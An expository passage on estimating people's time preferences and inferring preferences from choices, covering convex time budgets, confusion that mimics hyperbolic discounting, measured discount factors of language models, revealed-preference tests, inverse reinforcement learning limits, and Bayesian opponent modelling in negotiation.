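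The two figures come from different samples, but the correction can be just as large within a single sample. In *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity*, allowing for risk aversion lowered the estimated discount rate from 0.53 to 0.29.

The correction depends on how much else the person plans to spend at each date. If Ben was already going to spend $1,000 at each date, an extra $100 hardly changes what a dollar is worth to him, and his discount factor is back to 0.80. Choices between gambles also may not be the right way to measure curvature in choices over time.

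### Dividing a budget between two dates

*Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) measures patience and the curvature of utility with the same question. Its method, the convex time budget, has a person divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. A token usually buys more money at the later date, and the experimenter varies how much more. Someone with linear utility will put every token on whichever date is worth more to them, while someone whose utility flattens as the amount grows will usually want some money at both.

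If utility is the amount raised to the power a, and each dollar given up at the earlier date buys 1 + r dollars at the later one, the best division satisfies

later amount / earlier amount = [δ(1 + r)]^(1/(1 − a)),

where δ is the discount factor over the whole delay. Two divisions at different interest rates are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose each token is worth $1 in a year. When a token is worth 80 cents today, Ben puts 50 tokens on each date, which gives him $40 now and $50 later. When it is worth only 67 cents today, he puts about 60 tokens on the later date. A discount factor of 0.86 and a power of 0.7 fit both answers.

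Like a price list, the method is incentive-compatible because the experimenter pays one division, drawn at random. Andreoni and Sprenger had 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, each divide 45 budgets between an earlier and a later payment. The earlier payment came the same day, one week later or five weeks later, and the later payment came 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. Annual interest rates ranged from zero to more than 1,000 percent.

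They estimated average discount rates of 25 to 35 percent a year and, to their surprise, found no present bias. Utility was curved, but much less than studies of gambles had implied, and almost 35 percent of the students behaved as if their utility was linear. The students' answers to separate questions about gambles were unrelated to the curvature estimated from their budget choices. This suggests that Andersen and co-authors may have corrected for too much curvature, although students dividing about $20 are not closely comparable to Danish adults.

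Andreoni and Sprenger also took unusual care to make early and late payments equally reliable and convenient. Every cheque went to the student's locked campus mailbox, even those due the same day. Each student received two cheques whatever they chose, addressed both envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts inside the flaps. Students also got Andreoni's business card and were invited to call if a payment didn't arrive. In a separate survey, 97 percent said they trusted that the money would come. Andreoni and Sprenger suspect that some of the present bias found in earlier experiments was really doubt about being paid, or inconvenience.

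### Patient people who look impatient

A little doubt about whether a later payment will arrive can make a patient person look impatient. Suppose Ben's true yearly discount factor is 0.97, but he thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a payment due in a year will not arrive. He then values it at 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.82, of the same payment today. Debts and expected pay rises can have similar effects.

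| Ben's situation, if his true factor is 0.97 | Factor a one-year price list suggests |
| --- | --- |
| He sees a 15 percent chance that the later payment won't arrive | 0.82 |
| He has a debt at 25 percent interest and would use the money to reduce it | 0.80 |
| He expects to spend twice as much next year and can't borrow against it | 0.79 |

The last row again assumes that utility equals spending raised to the power 0.7. An extra dollar next year then adds 0.81 times as much utility as one today, before any discounting.

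An economist measuring Ben's true patience has to correct for all three. Ana only wants to know what he would accept for his later units, so she should correct for only some of them.

If Ben doubts that Ana will pay him in a year, she should correct for that doubt, because in the project he would sell his later units for immediate payment and wouldn't have to trust her. At a factor of 0.82, his five later units would be worth 2.8 present units to him, and an offer of 3 would look safe. At his true factor they are worth 4.6 to him, which is more than they are worth to Ana. But if he doubts that the project itself will pay, that doubt does lower the price at which he would sell.

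Doubt about being paid can also look like hyperbolic discounting. If Ben sees a 15 percent risk in any delayed payment, however short the delay, Ana would estimate his yearly discount factor at 0.14 from a one-month list and 0.92 from a three-year list. She can check for this by delaying both payments, for example offering one in one year and the other in two. The risk then applies equally to both and cancels out, leaving a yearly factor of 0.97.

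Ben's debt affects what he would accept for his later units, so Ana should not correct for it. If the debt lasts three years, he gains from selling those units at any price above about 2.6. An expected rise in income also affects the price, but a one-year list exaggerates the effect. Applying 0.79 for each of three years suggests that he would sell for about 2.5, but if his spending will double once and then stay level, the units are worth about 3.7 to him. Ana can avoid this error by using the same dates on her list as in the deal.

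Access to credit causes a more basic problem. As in the project example, people who can borrow and lend freely at one market rate should use that rate to choose between payments, however impatient they are, because they can then spend the money when they like. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who spread a $100 windfall over a lifetime would spend only about a penny more a day. Even when borrowing costs more than savings earn, choices between payments do not directly show how people discount consumption.

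People's circumstances affect their answers. Krupka and Stephens, whose work Cohen and colleagues describe, followed 1,194 people in the early 1970s and found that households demanded less interest to wait when their finances improved. In another study that Cohen and colleagues review, low-income participants' present bias in choices about money differed before and after payday, but their choices about when to work didn't change significantly. If Ben completes a list the week before his salary arrives, Ana may misjudge from it what he will accept the week after.

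People do not always follow a clear financial plan. In an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, some participants chose a smaller cheque immediately over a larger one two weeks later. More than half of them then waited over two weeks to cash it.

### Effort, food and survey questions

Because people can save money or borrow against it, some researchers use things that a person has to experience on a particular date. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked participants to schedule tedious work over future weeks. Participants who were allowed to revise their plans when the time came tended to postpone work. The method is incentive-compatible if participants have to do the work they schedule. Cohen and colleagues report that the estimated present-bias factor was 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money, where 1 means no bias.

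Choices about food and drink show a similar difference. In a study of thirsty participants, about 40 percent chose a smaller squirt of juice now over a larger one five minutes later. When the experimenters delayed both squirts by 20 minutes, only 20 percent chose the earlier one. People generally discount food and drink more steeply than money. Using effort to measure patience has a drawback, because an hour of dull work in the laboratory may replace an hour of dull work at home. Ana should measure Ben's patience with whatever they are trading, whether that is money or work over the next few weekends.

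Survey questions are much cheaper. Falk and co-authors built a short questionnaire from the questions that best predicted people's choices in experiments. They also found, in data from 80,000 people in 76 countries, that patience predicted saving. Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that real payments change people's answers in any consistent direction, although many comparisons were small. But Ben might gain by exaggerating his patience, unlike the people in these surveys.

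Even an honest answer is only a rough guide to a person's later behaviour. In one study, people completed the same price list twice, a year apart, and the correlation between their switching points was 0.44. In almost all the studies Cohen and colleagues reviewed, measures of patience explained less than 5 percent of the differences between people in behaviour such as saving or smoking. A short list that closely resembles the deal is probably more useful to Ana than a general measure of Ben's character.

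### Mistakes that look like impatience

Economists have usually treated hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones, as a preference. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested a different explanation, that people who find it difficult to value a payment in seven years may settle on an answer that depends too little on the length of the delay.

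One of their tests included questions with no delay. They asked participants to value $50 paid in 12 months, and also $50 reduced by 4 percent 12 times in a row and paid immediately. The second question has a correct answer, $30.64, however patient the participant is. The 500 participants answered both kinds of question in random order. Each had a 20 percent chance of a bonus, which depended on one of their answers about reduced payments or on a separate question about risk. The questions about delays were hypothetical.

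Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, just as they did with delays. The implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, for every 12 extra steps of shrinking. Although the shrinking payments involved no waiting, Enke and colleagues got a present-bias factor of 0.85 when they fitted the standard present-bias model to those answers, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of present bias.

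Each person also tended to make similar choices in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.34. That is high for this field, though it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were that their choices reflected what the payments were worth to them, and repeated some of the lists. Participants expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions and changed their answer on 60 percent of the repeated lists. The doubtful decisions looked much more hyperbolic, with the implied yearly discount rate falling by a factor of 4.5 between delays of about one month and seven years, compared with a factor of 2 for decisions people were sure of. Where people were sure and gave the same answer both times, the decline was a tenth as large as in the rest.

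The researchers conclude that mistakes cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That is a strong claim to base on a correlation, since people who are sure of their answers may differ in other ways. The payments were hypothetical, but 500 other participants who could win real food-delivery vouchers showed the same pattern over delays of up to a year.

Enke and colleagues also made the questions harder for some participants by writing amounts or dates as sums to work out, with 25 seconds to answer. These participants became less sure and less consistent, and their choices became more hyperbolic. Time pressure may account for some of this, because the researchers introduced it together with the sums.

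Some present bias survived these tests. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, people became slightly more patient, and this change was unrelated to how unsure they were. The shrinking questions did not show this effect. Comparing the same interval at two starting dates is therefore a much better test of present bias than comparing a short delay with a long one.

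Ana's greatest danger is extrapolating from a short delay. Suppose Ben would take $95 today over $100 in a month, because $5 seems about right for a short wait. Extrapolating from that choice would give a discount factor of 0.54 over a year, and over three years his five later units would appear to be worth only 0.8 units today to him. Ana might offer him 1 unit and expect him to be pleased. If he judges a three-year wait separately, he may want four times as much. Confusion can also make him look too patient over long delays, so Ana sees no room for a trade that would help them both.

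Splitting the delay into parts doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments in which people demanded about 40 percent more in total to wait when the experimenter asked about an interval in pieces. If a single question shows that Ben values a unit received in three years at 0.34 of one today, asking about each year separately might give 0.22.

A confused counterpart may also change his mind once someone explains the offer. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. If Ben's apparent impatience is confusion, he may find a low price acceptable at first and then change his mind after his accountant reviews it.

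Ana can reduce the risk by describing each choice simply, with the actual dates and amounts, repeating it later and asking Ben how sure he is. Telling him the implied interest rate may help less than she expects. In an experiment that Andreoni and Sprenger cite, information about outside interest rates made people only slightly more patient. If Ben's answers vary widely, she should treat his discount factor as a range and look for a price that works across most of it.

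### Discount factors of language models

The counterpart in a negotiation may also be a language model. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates the discount factors of such models using the economist John McCall's 1970 job-search task. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer, and can either accept the offer and earn that wage permanently or refuse it and see another the next day. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so researchers can infer the discount factor from the lowest wage the worker will accept.

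In a simple case, the benefit is 50 a day and every offer is either 100 or 200, with equal probability. A worker with a daily discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between accepting an offer of 100 and waiting. Accepting is worth 100/(1 − 0.5), or 200. Waiting brings 50 today and an equal chance of a job worth 200 or 400 tomorrow, so its value is 50 + 0.5 × 300, also 200. A worker who refuses 100 must therefore have a discount factor above 0.5. The researchers' version had a wider range of wages and a small chance each day that the worker would die.

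They tested eight models on this task: Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, and Microsoft's Phi 4, Phi 4 Reasoning and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. They tried Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick only on some of the other exercises. All are open models. The eight have 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems that companies now sell.

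Before estimating a discount factor, Cook and colleagues checked whether a model had a clear threshold, mostly refusing wages below it and accepting those above it. Gemma 3 nearly always had one, while Mistral v0.3 accepted almost everything. Almost all the models sometimes took a wage below the unemployment benefit, which makes no sense at any level of patience. Some clear thresholds did not correspond to any possible discount factor. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus had a clear threshold in 618 trials, but the researchers could calculate a discount factor for only 273 of them.

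The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, and they varied widely even when the model and task description stayed the same. If a period is a day, even a factor of 0.8 would make a payment a week away worth only about a fifth of the same payment today, which is hard to see as patience in the ordinary sense.

The models were more consistent in a simpler game, in which they divided a sum of money between themselves and another player. Most offered about half, whatever the size of the sum, although Gemma 3 kept nearly everything. But rewording the same problem as a currency trade made many models more selfish.

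Wording also had a large effect on apparent patience. Cook and colleagues compared the job search with an equivalent problem about selling a dividend-paying asset. Describing the problem as a job search raised the estimated discount factor of Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered that of Phi 4 by 0.38. Some models recognised the job-search problem from economics, so their answers may partly reflect what they had learned about solving it. If Ana is negotiating with such a model, she should test its patience with offers worded like the actual deal, and check that it has a clear threshold before she calculates a discount factor.

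## Inferring preferences from past behaviour

Ben made his past choices before he knew that Ana would use them to set a price, so he had no reason to mislead her, as he might when answering her questions. But he didn't make those choices to reveal his preferences, and Ana may not know what else he could have chosen or whether he made a mistake.

### Testing choices for consistency

If Ben buys one combination of goods when another would have cost him less, economists say he has revealed a preference for the one he bought. Suppose he hires a workshop and a van by the day. In March the workshop costs $20 a day and the van $10. In April the prices are reversed. The table gives two versions of his records.

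| | Hired in March | Hired in April | Spent each month | Cost of the other month's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent records | 4 workshop days, 1 van day | 1 workshop day, 4 van days | $90 | $60 |
| Consistent records | 1 workshop day, 4 van days | 4 workshop days, 1 van day | $60 | $90 |

In the inconsistent records, Ben could have hired April's combination in March and had $30 left for extra days. If he always likes extra days, he must prefer what he hired in March. But in April he turned down March's combination in the same way, so he must also prefer what he hired in April. No utility function can rank each combination above the other. In the consistent records, he couldn't afford the other month's combination in either month, so his choices don't conflict.

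With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain, in which Ben prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any such circle in which at least one of the rejected combinations was strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity will pass this test. Conversely, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases passes, some continuous and increasing utility function accounts for all of them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

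The theorem needs the assumption that people want more. Without it, Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits any purchase records, because someone who is indifferent between everything could have bought anything.

People who mostly know what they want may occasionally fail the test. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an index that Afriat later proposed to measure how serious the failures are. The index is the largest fraction of the buyer's spending at which the contradictions disappear, and it usually equals 1 only for someone who passes. Ben's inconsistent records score 0.67, because each time he could have bought the combination he rejected for two-thirds of what he spent.

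Even perfectly consistent records can leave Ana's question open. Suppose she wants to know whether Ben would rather have 1 workshop day and 4 van days, or 4 workshop days and 1 van day. Let w be the number of workshop days and v the number of van days. Both of these utility functions fit his consistent records:

U₁ = the smaller of 2w + v + 1 and w + 2v

U₂ = the smaller of 2w + v and w + 2v + 1

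Under either function, Ben hired the best combination that $60 could buy each month. But U₁ gives the combination with four van days 7 and the other 6, while U₂ reverses those scores. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that when purchases don't reveal which of two combinations someone prefers, preferences that fit the data can rank them either way. To learn which one Ben prefers, Ana would need to see what he hires in a month when he could afford either.

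Purchases of this kind also can't rule out diminishing value. Afriat showed that any records that pass the test fit some concave utility function, in which each additional unit is worth no more than the last. This matters to Ana because the curvature of Ben's utility function determines how large a trade he will want.

Economists have similar tests for choices over time. Echenique, Imai and Saito worked out which sets of choices fit exponential discounting, so Ana could in principle find out that no single discount factor explains Ben's past choices.

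### Inferring preferences with a model of choice

From a consistency test, Ana learns only whether some utility function fits Ben's choices. To estimate which one is likely, she can list several candidates, work out how probable Ben's choices would be under each, and give more weight to the candidates that make his choices more probable. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. Computer scientists call a similar method inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward function from actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good actions given a reward function.

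The method needs a behavioural model, and the most common one assumes that people are noisily rational, so they usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to

exp(α × U(a)),

where U(a) is the utility of the option. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably they choose the best option.

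Suppose a firm once offered Ben 3 units immediately or 5 units in three years, and he took the 3. Ana thinks his yearly discount factor is either 0.70 (impatient) or 0.95 (patient), with equal probability. The later payment was worth 1.72 units to him if the factor is 0.70 and 4.29 if it is 0.95. With α equal to 1, an impatient Ben would take the immediate payment 78 percent of the time and a patient Ben 22 percent of the time. Ana should therefore be 78 percent confident that he is impatient. A second choice of the same kind would raise her confidence to 93 percent.

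Her confidence depends on how careful she assumes Ben was. After one choice, she would be 98 percent confident if she assumed an α of 3, but only 56 percent confident if she assumed an α of 0.2.

### How people read each other's choices

People learn to make this kind of inference early. According to research described in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children realise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschool children can infer what someone likes when that person's choices don't look random.

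Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether adults reason as if working backwards from a noisily rational choice. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a set of options and which one somebody had picked. About half saw bags of sweets and the others saw sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet or could tolerate a particular shock.

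To see how the model ranks choices, suppose every sweet is worth either 1 or 2 units to the person choosing, and the observer starts with a 40 percent probability that X is worth 2.

| The person chose | Probability that X is worth 2 |
| --- | --- |
| A and X, instead of B and X | 40% |
| A and X, instead of B | 45% |
| X, instead of A | 51% |
| X, instead of A or B | 56% |

An observer learns nothing about how much a person likes a particular sweet, X, if the person would get it whatever they chose. The observer learns a little if the person takes two sweets instead of one, and the most if the person gives up two other sweets to get X.

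The students' average rankings matched the model closely, with a correlation of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The students also considered other explanations for a choice. When the researchers ranked the cards only by how likely each choice would be if the person liked X best, the correlation for sweets was −0.51. That rule fails when someone takes a bag of four sweets instead of a bag of one, because they would probably do so whatever they thought of X. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants didn't expect people to choose perfectly.

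These experiments tested how people reason about the choices of hypothetical people, not whether they correctly judge the preferences of anyone they know. Individuals also varied more than the averages suggest. The researchers analysed 39 students' rankings of shocks, and for 21 of the students, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks, fitted better than the full model.

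### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many are not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who assumed that mistakes were random would conclude from the daily smoking that the person wanted to smoke.

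Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements around a small town. The person may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and may discount hyperbolically. The model allows for both naive discounters, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated ones, who do. It calculates how probable the person's movements would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases.

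In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. Under the model, either she chose very erratically or she is naive and gave in to temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. In another example, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

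A model that includes hyperbolic discounting can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, a person went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking the longer route to the café. The model assigned a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

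Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is not clearly different from an even split. Their other results support the model better. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. Participants without that evidence tended to think of mistaken beliefs or simple preferences before temptation, and the model's inferences followed the same pattern.

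If Ana learns that Ben borrowed at 40 percent interest last year, she can explain it in at least three ways. He may care little about the future, he may have given in to a temptation he had planned to resist, or he may not have known that another lender charged 15 percent. She can check the last explanation by finding out which lenders he spoke to.

### Goals and errors that fit the same behaviour

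Evans and colleagues could draw these conclusions because they limited the kinds of mistakes a person might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such limits, an observer can infer nothing about preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that function. An observer could therefore attribute any goal to Ben and explain everything he does as the result of suitable mistakes.

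Several absurd explanations fit his behaviour perfectly:

- Ben wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always does what he wants.
- Ben wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever he wanted.
- Ben hates everything he does, and always picks the option he likes least.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a reversed version that fits the behaviour equally well. Suppose Ben wants to be comfortable in old age but often gives in to temptation. He would behave the same way if he wanted to be poor in old age but, apart from the same lapses, pursued the opposite of whatever he wanted.

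Choosing the simplest explanation would probably favour an absurd one over a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Once a program describes Ben's behaviour, the absurd explanations need only a few more lines, while a sensible explanation has to add a lot of detail about his biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what he will pay for chocolate or for wine. Reversing a sensible explanation adds hardly more than two minus signs to the program.

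Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The ambiguity affects some of Ana's decisions more than others. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the competing explanations all make the same predictions. If Ana only wanted to know whether Ben would accept an offer, she wouldn't have to choose between these explanations. But she can't tell whether the deal makes him better off without separating what he wants from his mistakes. If she acted on his behaviour alone, she could not rule out an error at least half as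 bad as the worst one possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a few assumptions about what people want and how they err may be enough to infer the rest. They call these assumptions normative because observing behaviour cannot establish them. People must already share some, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Ana can rule out all the absurd explanations by assuming that Ben wants more units. Afriat's test relies on a similar assumption about buyers.

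She needs further assumptions to distinguish impatience from temptation. For example, she might assume that Ben makes fewer mistakes when he has time to think, or that he usually means it when he says he regrets something. Evidence such as a complaint to a friend about last year's loan is itself behaviour she has to explain, so it can help her decide only if she makes assumptions like these.

### Two people with the same gym habits

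Even if an observer knows exactly how a person makes mistakes, some of that person's preferences remain hidden. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising in the next period has a value of −16, and the benefit one period later has a value of 30. The person can go home instead of joining or exercising, which has a value of 0. Outcomes t periods away are weighted by 1/(1 + t).

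At the start, joining and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it looks better than staying at home. But once the person has joined and has to decide whether to exercise, the value is

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is better. What happens depends on how the person deals with the change.

| Type of person | Joins? | Exercises? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | Yes | Yes |
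| Naive: doesn't foresee the change of mind | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated: foresees it | No | No |

An observer who saw only the sophisticated person would probably conclude that exercise wasn't worth much to them.

Suppose Ana knows that Dan and Erik are both naive and discount in this way. Dan has the costs and benefits above. Erik enjoys signing up for things, so joining is worth 1 unit to him. Exercise costs him only 2 units, but its benefit to him is also only 2. Both men initially prefer joining by 1 unit and later prefer going home by 1 unit. If both are noisily rational with α equal to 1, each joins 73 percent of the time and then goes home 73 percent of the time. Ana could not tell them apart by these choices, even if she watched them for years.

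The difference would matter if she offered to make sure that they exercised. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per period, exercising after joining would be worth 11 units to Dan and −0.2 to Erik. By that standard, her help would benefit Dan greatly but leave Erik slightly worse off.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any situation that ends after a limited number of steps and in which a choice can affect what happens next. If a noisily rational person discounts non-exponentially, an observer with unlimited observations of that situation cannot work out what the person would do if they discounted at a constant rate, even if the observer knows the person's discount function exactly. The only exception is a constant discount factor equal to the weight the person gives to a delay of one period, which is 0.5 for Dan and Erik.

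A limited ability to plan causes a related difficulty. Skalse and Abate represent it as a discount function that equals 1 for a fixed number of periods and 0 afterwards. The same function describes someone who foresees the later consequences but doesn't care about them. If Dan planned only one period ahead, he would see the costs of joining and exercising but not the benefit, and would stay at home. He would do the same if he knew about the benefit but didn't care about anything that far ahead.

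Ben may ignore the project's later payment because he places little value on it or because he hasn't looked that far ahead. Ana can learn more by explaining what the payment would let him do. If he then asks a higher price for it, he probably hadn't looked that far ahead.

### Why economists often assume a discount factor

Economists face a similar problem when they study decisions such as when to retire or how long to stay in education. They use dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose among a few options and each choice affects their later situation. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that choices in such models do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions. The economist John Rust also showed this.

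Suppose Ben owns a van and decides every year whether to have it serviced. A service costs him c units of utility today, including the nuisance, and brings G units next year. If he is noisily rational with α equal to 1, the logarithm of his odds of servicing the van is

δG − c,

where δ is his discount factor. Suppose G is 2 and he has the van serviced half the time, so the odds are even and their logarithm is 0. Then δ could be 0.95 and c could be 1.9, or δ could be 0.30 and c could be 0.6. Watching him for longer would give Ana a more precise estimate of how often he services the van, but would not help her choose between these explanations.

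She can separate δ and c if something changes the future benefit of a service but not the trouble it takes today. Suppose servicing an older van is just as much trouble but brings 5 units next year instead of 2, and Ben has the older van serviced 89 percent of the time, which makes his log odds about 2.1. The log odds for the two vans must differ by 3δ, so δ is 0.70 and c is 1.4. Economists call the assumption that both vans take the same trouble today an exclusion restriction.

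Abbring and Daljord (2018) proved in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one such comparison narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not necessarily to a single value. Suppose a change brings Ben 4 more units one year from now and 4 fewer two years from now. If his discount factor is δ, the change is worth 4δ − 4δ² to him, which is 0.84 whether δ is 0.3 or 0.7. Ana would need another comparison to decide between them.

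If Ben may also be present-biased, Ana has two unknown factors to estimate. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), she then needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Abbring and Daljord observe in their 2020 version that most researchers take the simpler course of fixing the discount factor in advance. If a study of people's spending gives their discount factor as 0.95, Ana should check whether the researchers estimated it or assumed it.

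### Showing preferences compared with describing them

Despite these limits, a few choices can predict a person's later choices better than the person's own description of what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's choices and another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

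The copy given past choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the copy given written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Participants could earn a bonus from the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write the instructions clearly and honestly.

The problem was mainly how participants wrote their instructions. Instructions written by an AI system worked about as well as the choices. Choices gave more accurate predictions for about half of the participants, instructions did for a quarter, and the two were equally accurate for the rest. People whose choices departed more often from the standard theory of risk were harder to predict either way, especially from their instructions.

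When participants had to give an agent either their choices or their instructions, they picked the one that was more accurate for them no more often than expected by chance. Ben may therefore be sincere but wrong when he tells Ana that his description of himself is a better guide than his record.

The advantage of 3 percentage points is modest, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. The experiment was also about risk, so it doesn't show that two choices would reveal how patient someone is. But Ellis and Huang found similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggests that the findings don't depend on one model.

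### Which past choices to look for

Ana will learn most from decisions that Ben could reasonably have made either way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied decisions in which people weigh one kind of mistake against another, and proved that an observer can identify their preferences more easily when the right decision is less certain. This holds even for people who don't decide optimally. Almost anyone would refuse a loan at 300 percent interest, so Ana would learn more from Ben's decision about a loan at 20 percent.

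She should also look for choices in different situations, especially situations that differ only in timing. Dan and Erik behave identically when they decide on the spot whether to exercise. Suppose the gym instead makes members commit one period in advance. Exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3, or 2 units, to Dan when he decides, but −2/2 + 2/3, or about −0.3 units, to Erik, so Dan will usually commit and Erik usually won't.

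Ordinary business records sometimes contain such changes. Suppose a supplier gives Ben 3 percent off if he pays immediately, and otherwise expects payment in 30 days. Paying early saves him the equivalent of 45 percent interest a year. If the supplier later allows 90 days but keeps the same discount, paying early saves only 13 percent a year. If Ben paid early before the change and waits afterwards, his yearly discount rate is probably between 13 and 45 percent, provided that he had enough cash both times and no cheaper source of credit. As with a short price list, Ana shouldn't assume that range applies to a payment in three years.

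The supplier might also ask him to choose his payment date a month before each bill arrives. If he chooses to pay immediately but then waits once the bill arrives, he is probably present-biased, like Carl.

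## Learning preferences from offers during the negotiation

Once Ana and Ben start bargaining, she can learn from every offer he makes. He knows that she is watching, so he may choose some offers to influence her. But making an offer is riskier for him than saying what he wants, because she can accept the offer.

Most research on learning preferences from offers comes from computer science, where programs negotiate with each other over deals with several issues. A program often has an opponent model, an estimate of the other side's preferences that it updates after each offer. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, point out that people may exchange as few as ten offers in a negotiation, while programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute. A method that works well for programs may therefore have too few offers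 to learn from when people negotiate.

### Bayesian models

Suppose Ben is selling Ana his van, and they have to agree on a price and a payment date. Ben wants a high price and early payment. Each term has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is Ben's ideal. Ana considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either Ben puts a weight of 0.7 on early payment and 0.3 on price, or the weights are reversed.

Ben first asks for immediate payment, which scores 1, at a price that scores 0.7. Ana refuses, and he lowers the price to one that scores 0.4 but still asks for immediate payment. If early payment matters more to him, with a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 for price, the first offer is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 to him and the second is worth 0.82. If price matters more and the weights are swapped, the offers are worth 0.79 and 0.58.

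To choose between the hypotheses, Ana needs some idea of how much Ben is holding out for at each stage. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, assume that a negotiator starts by asking for its ideal deal and then gradually settles for less. In their program, the assumed target falls by 0.05 each round. Actual offers won't match the target exactly, so they treat the difference as a random error with a normal distribution. After each offer, the belief in a hypothesis is proportional to

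previous belief × exp(−(u − target)² / 2σ²),

where u is what the offer would be worth to the counterpart under that hypothesis, and σ is the typical size of the error.

The table shows how Ana's belief changes if she assumes targets of 0.9 and 0.8 and an error of 0.1.

| | Assumed target | Worth to Ben if early payment matters more | Worth to Ben if price matters more | Belief that early payment matters more |
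| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any offer | | | | 0.50 |
| First offer | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Second offer | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

She learns more from the second offer because its value to Ben differs more between the two hypotheses. If Ben had opened with his ideal price and date, she would have learned nothing about the weights, because that offer is worth 1 to him under either hypothesis.

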